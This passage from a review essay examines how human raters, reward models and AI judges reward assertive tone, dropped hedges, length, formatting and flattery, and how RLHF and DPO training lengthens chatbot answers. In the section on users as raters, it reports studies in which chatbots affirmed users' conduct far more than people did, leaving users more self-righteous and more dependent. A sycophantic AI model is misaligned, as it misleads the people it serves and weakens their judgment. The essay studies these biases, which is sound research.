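An authoritative tone was the regression's other strong predictor, but a regression on existing pairs cannot show whether raters prefer the tone itself or whether it just tends to accompany good answers. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) varied the tone on purpose. Five models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and some had a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative or unsure of the topic. One group of crowd workers scored overall quality. A second group looked for specific kinds of error and was told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The three authors then checked a subset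 themselves.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors according to crowd workers | Factual errors according to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Sound unsure | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The two columns show opposite trends. The authors found the assertive answers the least accurate, but crowd workers marked them as the most accurate. Part of the authors' trend arises because the unsure answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The table also leaves out refusals, which were frequent when the model had to sound unsure. The authors knew what they were testing and describe their own labels as not strictly unbiased, but only a very large bias could turn 2.2% into 24.6%.

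Tone may influence raters by shaping their general impression of an answer's quality. Hosking and colleagues included some answers written for a different prompt. These were irrelevant, but workers also marked them down for factual errors, although their statements were just as true as before. Raters may likewise score an answer more favorably on everything else if it sounds knowledgeable.

Scores for overall quality also correlated with assertiveness, at 0.68, which could mean that workers like assertive answers or that they perceive good answers as assertive. Factual errors had a surprisingly small effect on the scores, so raters who are asked for one overall score evidently do not treat it as a score for accuracy. In an earlier round without any instruction about tone, an unjustified refusal lowered the score most, and a factual error lowered it much less.

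### Raters mark down doubt more than they reward certainty

A model can sound confident by claiming certainty or by never mentioning doubt. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four preference datasets for expressions of certainty and doubt. Phrases such as "I'm 100% certain" appeared slightly less often in chosen answers (2.72%) than in rejected ones (2.95%), although the researchers had expected raters to favour them. Hedges such as "I'm not sure, maybe" appeared in 4.47% of chosen answers and 5.02% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, plain statements did best. Raters chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones.

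Another experiment in the paper suggests that a plain statement is enough to sound confident. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, together with only the opening words of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on about 90% of the replies with emphatic openings, about 10% of those with hedged openings, and close to 90% of those with plain openings such as "The answer is". A model that learned from ratings like these would therefore be more likely to leave out hedges than to add emphatic phrases.

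These differences between chosen and rejected answers are small and are not adjusted for accuracy. That is a serious gap, because hedged answers can be less accurate. When Zhou and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to nine GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models, answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%. If hedged answers in the preference datasets were also wrong more often, raters who marked them down were partly marking down wrong answers. One of the four datasets has "synthetic" in its name, so it may not record human choices.

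The difference was far clearer in a public reward model trained on these datasets. Zhou and colleagues used the model to score short openings to answers about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The penalty for hedging matters more for training than the mild preference for plain statements over emphatic ones, because a language model can avoid the penalty most easily by dropping the hedge and leaving the rest of the answer unchanged.

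### Longer explanations and trust

The evidence on explanations is more about trust than preference. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025), people judged how likely a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were to be correct. They overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate.

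A rater who thinks the longer answer is more likely to be right will presumably mark it as better, but this is an inference, since nobody in that study chose between answers. Hosking and colleagues' quality scores are more direct evidence. Their crowd workers preferred longer answers up to the length at which the text began to repeat itself, so they did object to padding once they could see it. They seem less able to notice padding when every sentence says something new but most are unnecessary.

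### When the rater is the person being flattered

Crowd workers who compare answers to a stranger's question have little reason to take a correction personally, but users do. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied approval of users' conduct rather than agreement on facts. They found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants to see how such approval affects those who receive it.

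The preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments in detail. In the first, 804 people read about a quarrel from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who is in the wrong. The researchers chose quarrels in which the forum had blamed the writer and GPT-4o had not. Each participant imagined being the writer and read one reply, which either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot set up either to endorse their actions or not to.

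Participants rated the quality of the agreeing replies about 9% higher in both experiments. On the seven-point scale, the estimated effects were 0.64 points for the imagined quarrel and 0.46 for the real one. Participants also trusted the agreeing model more and were more willing to use it again. They became more convinced that they were in the right, by about 2 points out of 7 for the imagined quarrel and 1 point for the real one, and less willing to apologise or make amends. In the *Science* version, according to The Decoder, neither a neutral, machine-like tone nor a label saying the reply came from an AI counteracted the effect.

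The half-point gain is small compared with the change in people's opinion of themselves, and it is an average over separate groups. Each participant saw one reply or one chatbot, never two side by side, so the experiments do not show how often an agreeing answer would win the kind of comparison used in training. The experiments also had no answer key, so some of the agreeing replies may have been right. "Wrong" means that a forum blamed the writer, and the researchers note that their human comparison answers probably reflect American norms. In the live experiment, nobody outside the conversation knew who had been at fault, and the researchers had steered people towards ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts.

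The 9% may also reflect more than a taste for flattery. The agreeing replies persuaded people that they were in the right, and someone who has been persuaded will naturally think the reply was good. The agreeing chatbot also mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, so the two versions differed in more than agreement.

### Liking, believing or not checking

Two features of a study's design help most in separating the possible reasons for a bias: whose belief is at stake, and whether the rater knows or can find out the truth. Sharma and colleagues' crowd workers were judging responses to someone else's misconception, so wounded pride is an unlikely motive, though they could still have rewarded the agreeing paragraph for being kind. They also could not look anything up. They did worse on claims that sound more plausible, as would be expected if they shared the user's error, but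 also if they didn't know the truth and judged the writing instead. Asking them beforehand what they believed would have distinguished these two explanations.

Cheng and colleagues' experiments come closest to showing that people like being agreed with, but without an answer key they cannot show whether people rated agreeing replies higher because they liked the verdict or because they believed it. Agreement raised rated quality by about 9% both when people discussed their own conduct in an eight-round live chat and when they read a single written reply about conduct they only imagined was theirs. The two formats differ in too many other ways for this comparison to count for or against the conjecture about author-coupled labelling.

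In the error-marking task in Hosking and colleagues' study, there was no user to please. Workers only had to say whether an answer contained a factual error, so neither kindness nor a liking for agreement explains why they missed more errors in assertive text. They were also allowed to search the web. Some may have already believed the false claims in the answers, but that would not explain why instructing the models to change their tone affected the result so much. Most likely, the workers did not check the claims, and tone influenced how much they felt they needed to.

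A cleaner experiment would record what each rater believes about a claim, attribute the claim to a user in only half of the prompts, and give half of the raters the correct answer. None of these studies does all three. If raters who had the correct answer still preferred answers that agreed with the claim, but only when a user believed it, the reason would have to be tact or a liking for agreement. If the preference disappeared once raters had the correct answer, ignorance or error would be the better explanation, and the raters' recorded beliefs would show which.

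### Clinicians as raters

If ignorance is a large part of the problem, experts should judge answers better. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), an August preprint from the Swiss university EPFL, analysed 26,804 blind comparisons of answers to clinical questions. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries compared answers from 13 language models. They voted for the better answer and also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria that included accuracy and harmlessness.

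The researchers conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety. Their most familiar kind of evidence is a leaderboard, on which the model clinicians preferred most received unsafe scores for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up. But some models were tested on more of the difficult cases that involve images, so the differences between models may come from the cases. The individual votes are more informative because the same clinician scored both answers to the same question. About 5,170 votes had the necessary scores, and they divide as follows (the first two columns were calculated by subtraction from the rates in the paper).

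| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Scores equal | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |

In the study by Elhassan and colleagues, clinicians who saw a difference in accuracy voted for the more accurate answer about 97% of the time, and those who saw a difference in harmlessness voted for the safer one about 93% of the time. These figures don't fit well with the paper's title. Elhassan and colleagues instead emphasise that the chosen answer was no more accurate than the other in 39% of votes, and no safer in 46%. This matters for training because each of those votes still enters the data as a win. But when two answers tie on accuracy, the rater isn't making a mistake by choosing between them on some other basis.

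The agreement between votes and scores may also be partly spurious, because a clinician who prefers one answer may score it higher on everything. Hosking and colleagues' workers similarly reported factual errors in answers whose only fault was irrelevance. Scores from a second clinician who had not seen the vote would have been a better test.

Elhassan and colleagues also measured how well different features predict the votes, using pseudo-R², which is 0 when the features add nothing and approaches 1 as prediction becomes perfect. Accuracy and harmlessness together reached 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness, which the researchers call surface features, reached 0.588, and all the features combined reached 0.731. Because the first two figures add up to far more than the third, the two groups of features must largely measure the same thing. Adding the surface features to accuracy and harmlessness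 raises the figure by at most 0.18, and the reverse raises it by at most 0.14. Calling completeness a surface feature is also debatable in medicine, where an answer that leaves out a warning sign is worse. Length fits the label better, and the answers clinicians preferred were systematically longer than the ones they rejected.

These experts seldom voted against their own judgment of accuracy, but it is unclear how much better they did than laypeople would have, because nobody gave laypeople the same pairs. The study also did not vary whether an answer agreed with the user. Accuracy was hard to judge even with expertise, and clinicians agreed with one another less about accuracy than about how confident or fair an answer was.

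The time raters have may matter as much as their training. Hosking and colleagues paid crowd workers 60 pence for each pair of answers they checked for errors. The median worker earned more than £13 an hour, and so spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time, the worker had to read the prompt and both answers, check each answer for seven or more kinds of error, and verify the facts with a search engine.

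## Tests of reward models and AI judges with paired answers

Raters' preferences can shape a chatbot only if the reward reflects them. Sharma and colleagues found that the reward model behind Claude 2 sometimes scored a well-written falsehood above a correction, but the two paragraphs they compared differed in many ways. Later researchers have tried to change one feature at a time. Their tests also work on AI judges, the language models that developers prompt to compare answers, so they can help show whether replacing human raters with AI removes the problem.

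### Changing one feature at a time

A counterfactual pair is two versions of an answer that differ in one feature. A researcher might take an answer about the benefits of exercise, have a language model rewrite it to flatter the user, and record which version the reward model scores higher. If nothing else changed, any difference in score comes from the flattery.

In practice, adding one feature to an answer usually changes something else too. For example, a model that adds flattery may also smooth an awkward sentence. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem by rewriting each answer twice. GPT-4o first added the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewrites instead of using the original, so GPT-4o had edited both versions.

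The test used 100 constructed pairs of answers for each of five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The sycophancy questions contained an opinion, for example that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The vagueness questions were about research on language processing, where a good answer has to be specific. Three people judged each pair, and their majority vote counted as the human preference. The judges were crowd workers for four of the features and three of the paper's authors for vagueness.

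The researchers then tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The table shows how often the reward models and the human majority each chose the version with more of the feature, and how often the models disagreed with the majority about a pair, which the paper calls miscalibration.

| Feature | Reward models chose it | People chose it | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | about 15% |
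| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | substantial |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often | over 50% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% |
| Sycophancy | slightly less often than people | about 50% | about 40% |

If the reward models and people had chosen independently at the rates in the table, they would have disagreed on about 19% of the structure pairs, because both nearly always chose the list. They actually disagreed on 15%, which is only a little better. For jargon, independent choices would give 49% disagreement, so the reward models' choices were almost no help in predicting which answers people preferred.

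On sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering version as often overall as people did, but often disagreed with them about individual pairs. The three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75 to 85% of the time. People may not have had a settled preference. The paper's agreement statistic implies that the three raters were unanimous on only about 22% of the sycophancy pairs, and picking between the two answers at random would produce unanimity 25% of the time. Raters could also declare a tie, which makes unanimity rarer. If so, the AI judges consistently preferred agreeable answers where people had no consistent view.

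The flattery in these pairs was mild. GPT-4o's instructions were to validate the user's perspective and mirror their language without going over the top. Most of the questions had no correct answer, so the test measures a preference for an agreeable manner, not for agreement with false claims.

### Tracing the bias to the training data

All four reward models learned from the same public collection of preference pairs, released by Skywork. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of these pairs. When only one of the two answers was structured as a list, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. A reward model could learn both patterns, though the structured answers may also have been better in other ways.

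The imbalance explains less of the reward models' preference for longer answers. Length had about the same relationship to human choices in the training data as in the rewritten pairs, where people mostly preferred the shorter version but the reward models favoured the longer one. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with human choices on the rewritten pairs and at +0.36 with the reward models' choices. So the reward models did not simply reproduce their raters' preferences, and may have used length itself as a sign of quality.

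To reduce the bias, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected one. They then trained the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they also included some ordinary examples. The average gap between the reward models' preference rates and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, while scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

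Disagreement on individual pairs fell less, from 39.4% to 32.5%. Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness, down about 23 points, and jargon, down about 17. The changes for length, structure (up from 12.6% to 17.3%) and sycophancy (up from 40.6% to 44.4%) were too small to distinguish from chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the rises for structure and sycophancy to overcorrection, since the reward models had not initially favoured lists or flattery more than people did. Human preference is a questionable target for flattery, because a developer might want a reward model that favours flattery less than people do. This study counts such a model as miscalibrated.

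### When a longer answer deserves to win

Length is harder to judge than flattery because extra words can carry extra information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, propose that an AI judge's view of an answer *z* to an instruction *x* has two parts:

$$Q(z|x) \propto D(z|x) + H(z|x)$$

*D* is desirability, the chance that the judge accepts the answer regardless of its length. It depends on qualities such as correctness and consistency. *H* is "information mass", measured as conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the answer a reader could not have predicted from the instruction.

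To test the idea, they used GPT-4 both to write answers and to judge them against its own ordinary answers. Repeating an answer three times made it longer without adding information, and the repeated version won less than half of its comparisons. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details did much worse than ordinary ones, even though the amount of information was kept similar, so GPT-4 was evidently not judging by length alone. When the researchers varied the amount of information instead, detailed answers beat ordinary ones and ordinary ones beat concise ones. A prompt asking for detail, relevance and logic raised GPT-4's win rate from 50% to 70%.

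But entropy measures how unpredictable a text is, and an invented date is as unpredictable as a real one. Under the formula, more information also raises the score, however narrow the question is. In one of the paper's examples, where the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 500 words, while people preferred a shorter one.

A judge should prefer a longer answer if the user needs the extra material. Someone setting up a router needs every step, but someone asking whether a tweet is offensive needs only a verdict and possibly a reason. Information mass doesn't account for this difference, so a judge that favors answers with more of it could reward over-explanation without rewarding repetition.

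Some newer reward models have the opposite bias, against long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a wordy correct answer (477 words). An older, DeBERTa-based reward model picked the correct answer over the wrong one more reliably when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer models did so less reliably, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a wordy correct one. The developers of these newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for length. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes a similar risk in reward models that subtract points for verbosity, where the deduction can outweigh the better content of a longer answer.

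AI judges have changed in the same direction. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, compared two judges from 2024 with five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They padded the better of two answers and counted how many verdicts changed, beyond those that changed when they sent the same prompt twice. The 2026 judges changed 10 to 19 verdicts in 100 against the padded answer, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded padding. Marking down the padded answer may be partly sound judgment, since both answers were correct and differed mainly in clarity, but the prompt had told the judges to ignore length. The padding was redundant by design, so the test doesn't show how current judges treat text that is informative but unnecessary.

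### Style against correctness

Some benchmarks pair a correct answer with a wrong one written in a more attractive style. *RM-Bench* (2024) does this for chat, code, maths and safety questions. Each question has a correct and a wrong answer, each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that this gives nine possible comparisons per question. They count as Easy when the correct answer has the more elaborate style, Normal when the styles match, and Hard when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. A reward model that responds only to content should do equally well on all three.

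The 2024 paper tested nearly 40 reward models, and even the leading ones struggled to beat guessing when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. Scores have since improved a lot. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports its developers' own tests of a family of open reward models. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 90.3% on Easy comparisons and 54.8% on Hard ones, where the wrong answer's elaborate style nearly cancelled the advantage of being right. The best 8-billion-parameter version scored 97.6% and 93.5%. Size explains only part of the difference, since an 8-billion-parameter version built on Qwen3 scored 70.1% on Hard while one built on Llama 3.1 scored 86.5%.

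RM-Bench varies the length and formatting of answers but not whether they agree with the user or express doubt, and reward models that do well on it can still fail on agreement and doubt. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, by adding a user's suggested answer to factual and reasoning questions. They kept only questions on which the reward model ranked the correct answer first without a suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the models sided with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. The Skywork model that had scored 86.5% on RM-Bench Hard did so 31% of the time. Ignorance is a poor explanation for these errors, since the models could identify the correct answers without the suggestion.

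Expressions of doubt also lowered scores. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers. All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When only the correct answer was hedged, they ranked it above a wrong one 22.6% less often on average. Because the hedge was the only change, this is stronger evidence of a bias against doubt than the earlier finding that hedges were slightly less common in the answers raters chose.

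Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, made the broadest comparison, testing 11 AI judges and seven reward models. They started with pairs of answers in which people had marked one as better. A language model then removed a feature from the better answer and added it to the worse one, and a stronger model discarded pairs in which the worse answer now seemed better. The table shows the percentage of originally correct verdicts that became wrong after these edits.

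| Rater | Agreement or flattery | Assertive tone | Formatting | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (AI judge) | 39.7 | 35.3 | 41.1 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-8B (AI judge) | 26.9 | 17.7 | 22.4 | 41.2 |
| o4-mini (AI judge) | 14.8 | 10.3 | 13.7 | 30.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (AI judge) | 8.1 | 5.9 | 22.1 | 11.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B v0.2 (reward model) | 13.6 | 21.6 | 46.8 | 22.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 13.7 | 6.3 | 20.4 | 15.5 |

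The low percentages probably overstate the bias, because some verdicts would change regardless of the rewriting. Across all 12 features in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong but also 291 from wrong to right. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, a clear shift toward wrong verdicts.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also one of the three AI judges that, as a group, chose the flattering version in 75 to 85% of Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs. In this test, flattery reversed only 8% of its correct verdicts. The likely reason is that the earlier pairs were otherwise about equally good, while here the flattering answer was already worse. A preference for flattery can decide nearly every close comparison and still rarely outweigh a clear difference in quality. This makes training more likely to reward flattery on questions with no agreed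 answer, and on questions where the reward model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Are AI raters cleaner than people?

The argument for RLAIF starts from the fact that human raters can be tactful, get tired and skip fact-checks. A developer can give an AI judge a written principle, such as preferring the accurate answer even when it contradicts the user, and the judge will apply the same text to every pair. Outsiders can read the principle and object to it, whereas the reasons behind thousands of human ratings are hard to recover. AI judges are also cheap enough that a developer can ask about each pair twice, with the answers in both orders.

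*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) cites an earlier result that GPT-4, when judging chat assistants, agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. AI judges have also become steadier. Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping the order of two answers changed 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for the two judges from 2024, beyond chance, but at most 6 in 100 for those from 2026. A false claim that most people preferred the worse answer also had very little effect on the 2026 judges.

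High overall agreement can hide a bias, though. If a judge disagrees with people on 20% of pairs and most of those disagreements favour the more flattering answer, training will still steadily push the model towards flattery. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three of the four AI judges it studied favoured longer answers and the fourth, from Skywork, did not, a difference that an average agreement rate can hide.

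Judges that give consistent verdicts can still be biased. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Six of them repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts when given the same prompt again, yet all eight were biased in at least three of 12 tests. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. These models and the 2026 language-model judges mostly changed their verdicts on the same prompts, so combining different AI judges may not average out their errors. The researchers caution that some of the rewrites may have changed more than the tone.

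It is less clear how much written principles help. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked only which response was better, so their result on flattery doesn't test a judge that has been told to discount it. Lukassen and colleagues told their judges to ignore the order of the answers, which the 2026 language models largely did but the typed decision models did not. A prompt can also introduce bias. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge saw a few worked examples and then decided whether to accept answers to questions from two datasets. When most of the examples were acceptances, it accepted 86% of answers on one dataset and 83% on the other, 29.5 and 19.5 percentage points above the human consensus. Examples skewed towards rejection had almost no effect. A more direct test of RLAIF would give a judge the same flattering pairs with and without a written rule against flattery.

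The AI judges in these tests favoured flattering answers even though the flattery was not aimed at them, so a bias towards flattery does not require a rater who enjoys being flattered. The judges might have learned the bias from ordinary text or from earlier preference training. The training data that could settle this is not public for the commercial judges.

### From a biased score to a changed model

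Even a clear bias in the reward doesn't necessarily change a trained chatbot much. Most of these tests record only which version won, not by how much. If flattering answers won 80% of comparisons by a tiny margin, they would change a model far less in training than if they won 60% by a wide margin.

The effect of training also depends on the starting model's own habits, as Shapira and colleagues' formula shows. GPT-4o wrote the flattery in Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs on request, and if a small model rarely writes such sentences, training has few of them to reinforce. But a reward can also favour many features that no benchmark includes, and training may reinforce those instead.

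Counting only reversed verdicts can also understate the bias. For several cues, including emotional tone and fake citations, Lukassen and colleagues found that a typical typed decision model's verdict stayed the same but its probability shifted by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24% of prompts. If a developer used that probability as a reward, these shifts would affect training.

*RM-Bench* reports a strong correlation between its scores and the performance of models trained with the reward models it tests. That makes it useful for choosing a reward model, but overall performance does not measure whether a chatbot has become wordier or more agreeable. Fein and colleagues did not train a chatbot against any of their five reward models, and they note that the starting model, training algorithm and sampling method may affect how far a bias spreads.

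## Training experiments on length and confident tone

A biased reward matters only if training on it changes what a chatbot writes. Length is the easiest feature to check, because a program can count it before and after training. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports the founding experiment, which trained 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama in three settings that differed mainly in where the preferences came from. In WebGPT, people had compared long answers to open questions. In Stack, upvotes on technical question-and-answer sites served as preferences. In RLCD, a model answered each prompt twice, once with instructions to be helpful and once with instructions to be unhelpful, so nobody had to compare the answers.

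In each setting, the researchers fitted a reward model, then trained an SFT model against it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Answers became longer in every setting. The table gives their average lengths in tokens, which are words or word fragments.

| Setting | Source of preferences | Length before | Length after | Share of reward gain not due to length |
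|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human comparisons | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack | Upvotes | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | Generated by a model | 59 | 94 | 27% |

Singhal and colleagues calculated the last column by sorting the answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and comparing the average reward within each bin. Suppose short answers score 1 and long answers score 2, both before and after training. If training moves the model from 80% short answers to 20%, the average reward rises from 1.2 to 1.8, even though answers of the same length score no higher than before. The gain within bins is zero, so length accounts for all of the improvement. On WebGPT, the total gain was 0.82 and the gain within bins was 0.02.

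The 2% is imprecise because old and new answers on WebGPT and Stack hardly overlapped in length, so few length bins held many of both. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the new answers closer to the old lengths, the shares were 15% for WebGPT, 57% for Stack and 19% for RLCD. Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers were capped in length and were already near the limit before training.

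The calculation also cannot tell whether the longer answers deserved their higher scores, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that they may have.

### A reward for length alone

In the next experiment, Singhal and colleagues removed the reward model and put a formula in its place:

$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

*L* is the target length, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly the target length scores 1, and an answer of half or 1.5 times that length scores 0.5. The formula does not take the answer's content into account. A panel of 12 AI judges then compared the trained models with the SFT model on 500 prompts per setting. As a check, the judges also compared an ordinary SFT answer with the longest of eight SFT answers.

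| Setting | Trained on the reward model | Trained on length alone | Longest of eight SFT answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230 tokens) | 56% (118) | 48% (141) |
| Stack | 58% (257 tokens) | 59% (252) | 57% (249) |
| RLCD | 63% (94 tokens) | 64% (98) | 52% (117) |

Training with a reward for length alone reproduced nearly all of the improvement. The last column is evidence against the explanation that AI judges simply like long answers. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight SFT answers was longer than the answers from length training, yet the judges preferred it only slightly more than half the time. They must have been responding to something else that the length training had changed.

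Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty led the model to lengthen its answers with description instead of repetitive filler. Such filler is improbable under the starting model, so a model that must write more while staying close to the starting model has to add description. When they removed the penalty, the answers grew to more than 160 tokens on WebGPT and RLCD, but the win rates dropped to 53% and 51%. The experiment therefore does not show that the judges rewarded length alone, but it does show that a rising win rate is poor evidence that a chatbot has learned anything about quality from a reward model. Every win rate here comes from AI judges, and people might have judged differently.

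### What kept answers short

Some of the countermeasures tested on WebGPT offer better evidence of over-explanation. In one, the researchers rescaled each reward by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running measure of spread. The resulting model wrote 128 tokens per answer, compared with 230 for ordinary PPO, and the judges preferred its answers 49% of the time. The roughly 100 extra tokens in the ordinary PPO answers therefore gave them no measurable advantage.

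The same rescaling did worse elsewhere, winning 46% of comparisons on Stack and 41% on RLCD. Tripling the KL penalty lost in all three settings. Subtracting points for length kept the reward from rising on WebGPT and Stack, and on RLCD it produced shorter answers that won only 44% of the time. When training worked with one of these changes to PPO, the answers were still longer than the SFT model's.

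Singhal and colleagues then looked for the cause in the reward models. In the preference data, the longer answer was preferred in only 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. But across eight answers to the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. The correlation was strongest for WebGPT, even though its data had the smallest imbalance.

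During training, the reward model seems to have relied on length when it could not otherwise predict which answer people preferred. On most pairs, its scores for the two answers stayed close together, so it never learned which was better. The pairs on which it became confident were mostly those in which the longer answer had won, and when it was confidently wrong, it had usually picked the longer answer. The WebGPT reward model agreed with the human choice on 61.5% of pairs, only about 6 points more often than a rule of always picking the longer answer.

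One remedy was to discard pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one at each difference in length. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy dropped to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the reward's correlation with length stayed at 0.62. But on Stack the correlation vanished, and the model trained on the new reward wrote 148 tokens per answer, down from 203 before preference training. The judges preferred it to the ordinary PPO model 57% of the time. The same algorithm shortened answers on Stack once the reward changed, which is the study's clearest sign that reinforcement learning does not have to lengthen them.

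### Length under DPO

DPO has no separate reward model that could learn to favor length, but Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that it lengthens answers too. They trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons and on Reddit summaries. Chosen answers were slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogue data and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. After DPO, the model wrote answers about twice as long as those in its training data, and a weaker penalty for diverging from the starting model made them longer still.

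Most of the growth in length came early. On the dialogue task, answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the model highest at that point. Further training made the answers longer without making them better.

Park and colleagues corrected this with one extra term in the DPO loss. To the quantity inside σ they added

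$$\alpha\,|y_w|-\alpha\,|y_l|$$

where the bars stand for length in tokens and α sets the strength. Suppose α is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one. The term adds 1, so before any training the formula already gives the chosen answer a 73% chance of winning, and the training step shrinks from 0.50 to 0.27 of its full size. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the implied chance is 27% and the step grows to 0.73. Training therefore learns most from the pairs in which the shorter answer won.

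With this term, the model's answers stayed close in length to the SFT model's. At a given setting of the KL penalty, their win rate as judged by GPT-4 did not change significantly, even though GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers. Among models matched for answer length, those trained with the term won nearly 20% more often on dialogue and nearly 15% more often on summaries. The researchers tested only one model size, and Rafailov and colleagues later found that length had the most influence in their smallest model.

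Park and colleagues investigated why a difference of 3 or 4 tokens in the data would double the length of the output. They examined the implicit reward that a DPO model gives an answer, which is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the answer's probability. This reward had little or no relation to length on the training pairs, but length explained 30 to 46% of its variation on answers that the trained model wrote itself. They conclude that the implicit reward becomes unreliable on text unlike the training data, much as Gao and colleagues had found for ordinary reward models.

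That correlation with length is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of it would appear after almost any training. The change in an answer's log probability is the sum of the changes for each token. When the trained model writes the answer itself, it tends to pick tokens that training has made more probable, so the changes are positive on average and a longer answer tends to have a larger total. The doubling in length is a solid finding, but its cause is less certain.

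*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes longer answers to DPO's loss, which it describes as sensitive to length. The loss uses a sum over tokens, which may explain the sensitivity. If training shifts every token's term by 0.01, the sum moves by 0.5 for a 50-token answer and by 2 for a 200-token answer, so long answers carry more weight in the loss for the same change in the network. Models trained with the paper's corrected version of DPO wrote answers 10 to 40% shorter and performed better. If this account is right, even perfectly balanced ratings could produce longer answers under standard DPO.

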